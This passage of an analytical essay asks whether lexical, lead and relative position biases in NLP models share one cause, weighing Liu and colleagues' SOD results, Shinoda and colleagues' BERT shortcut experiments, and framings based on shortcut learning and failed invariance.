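Liu and colleagues' results support the premise about skewed data for lexical bias and relative position bias, but less clearly for lead bias. For lead bias, fine-tuning in the final version of their paper clearly favours the biased items on only two of four datasets, Newsroom and Mutual, and the bias on Mutual may be a preference among options rather than lead bias. Position bias can also arise without skewed data, as in small models that preferred the start of a list even though their task gave every position equal weight. A lexical bias such as linking "nobody" to contradiction can come only from data, because nothing in a transformer's design could create that link.

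Biases with the same cause can still behave differently. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) trained BERT and RoBERTa on questions that any of three shortcuts could solve. The answer was always in the first sentence, which was also the sentence most similar to the question, and it was the only name of the right type in the passage. The researchers then tested the models on questions that only one of the shortcuts could solve. On both datasets they used, both models did best where the first-sentence shortcut worked, so the models had learned the position cue more readily than the cues based on words or types.

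Shinoda and colleagues also added counterexamples to BERT's training data. On SQuAD, BERT did equally well with and without the first-sentence cue once 70% of the training examples were counterexamples. But it still did better on questions with the most-similar-sentence cue at almost every proportion of counterexamples. On a multiple-choice dataset, BERT needed 80% counterexamples to do equally well with and without a single trigger word, and 90% for word overlap. Balancing the data just enough to remove the position bias could therefore leave a lexical bias in place.

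The premise that one method reduces all three biases is weaker still. SOD uses a different training loss for NLI than for other tasks. In the final version of Liu and colleagues' paper, it raises the non-biased score by 0.4 points on SNLI and 1.1 on QNLI, and they don't report a significant improvement on either dataset. They also didn't try random-position training on NLI. A benefit would have been some evidence that positions matter there, but a failure would have been little evidence that they don't, because random positions keep the tokens in order, so a word after "Hypothesis:" stays after it.

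Large gains on all three biases wouldn't show that they are one problem, because more varied training data helps with almost any shortcut. Researchers have also used product-of-experts training against first-sentence answers, unfamiliar distances and trigger words, but with a different bias-only model for each. Because this general method needs separate information about each cue, its use on all three supports grouping them as shortcuts rather than as position biases.

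### A position that depends on words

One finding favours a closer connection between relative position bias and lexical bias. *Look to the Right* defines the relative position of an answer as its distance from the nearest word that the text shares with the question. To use relative position as a shortcut, BERT has to find a shared word and then choose the text on one side of it, so the shortcut requires both lexical and positional information.

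Researchers consequently classify this bias differently. Song and colleagues treat the use of shared words to locate nearby answers as an overlap shortcut, while Liu and colleagues cite *Look to the Right* as their source for relative position bias. However, Liu and colleagues tested a different definition of relative position bias, which measures distance from the previous answer.

The mixed case also doesn't support the general claim. It shows that some shortcuts combine a word with a place, as in the field-bound account of "nobody". It doesn't follow that every lexical cue is positional, or the reverse.

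### Shortcut learning or failed invariance

Shortcut learning is one of two other candidates if position bias is the wrong name for all three biases. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, a survey that Liu and colleagues cite, lists lexical bias, overlap bias, position bias and style bias side by side. All three of Liu and colleagues' biases fit under shortcut learning without any argument about field names.

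The other candidate is a failure of invariance, meaning that a model's decision changes when the input changes in form but not in meaning. He, Zheng and Han (2026), in *A Survey on Selection Bias in Large Language Models*, use this idea to group the effects of option order, option labels and the location of evidence. They still distinguish position bias from label bias. They call broader lexical shortcuts "adjacent" to their subject unless the shortcuts affect choices between equivalent versions of an input.

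| Case | Shortcut learning | Failed invariance |
|---|---|---|
| Lead bias learned from news | Included | Left out, because an article's sentences aren't interchangeable |
| Answers at unfamiliar distances | Included | Included only if parts of the input can change places |
| "Nobody" as a sign of contradiction | Included | Included only if a synonym counts as a change of form |
| Word overlap on HANS | Included | Left out, because the new word order changes the right answer |
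| Preference for a letter or slot | Included only if it worked on the training data | Included |
| U-shaped accuracy curve | Unclear | Included |

Word overlap is the hardest case for the invariance view. "The doctor paid the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor" contain the same words but mean different things. A model that relies on overlap treats them alike, so its answer stays the same when it should change. A test that only reformats inputs without changing their meaning can't detect this error.

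Shortcut learning has the opposite gap, because a preference for the first slot isn't, strictly speaking, a shortcut if the correct options in a dataset are in random order. The preference doesn't predict the right answer. Song and colleagues stretch the term to cover such cases. They distinguish "instinctive" shortcuts, which a model brings to the prompt, from "acquired" ones, which it picks up from the worked examples. Position then has to appear in both categories, since a general preference for the first or last option is instinctive, while a link between an answer and the location of a particular piece of text is acquired.

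Liu and colleagues' experiments rely only on the idea of a shortcut, because neither SOD nor their biased and non-biased splits require the cue to be positional.
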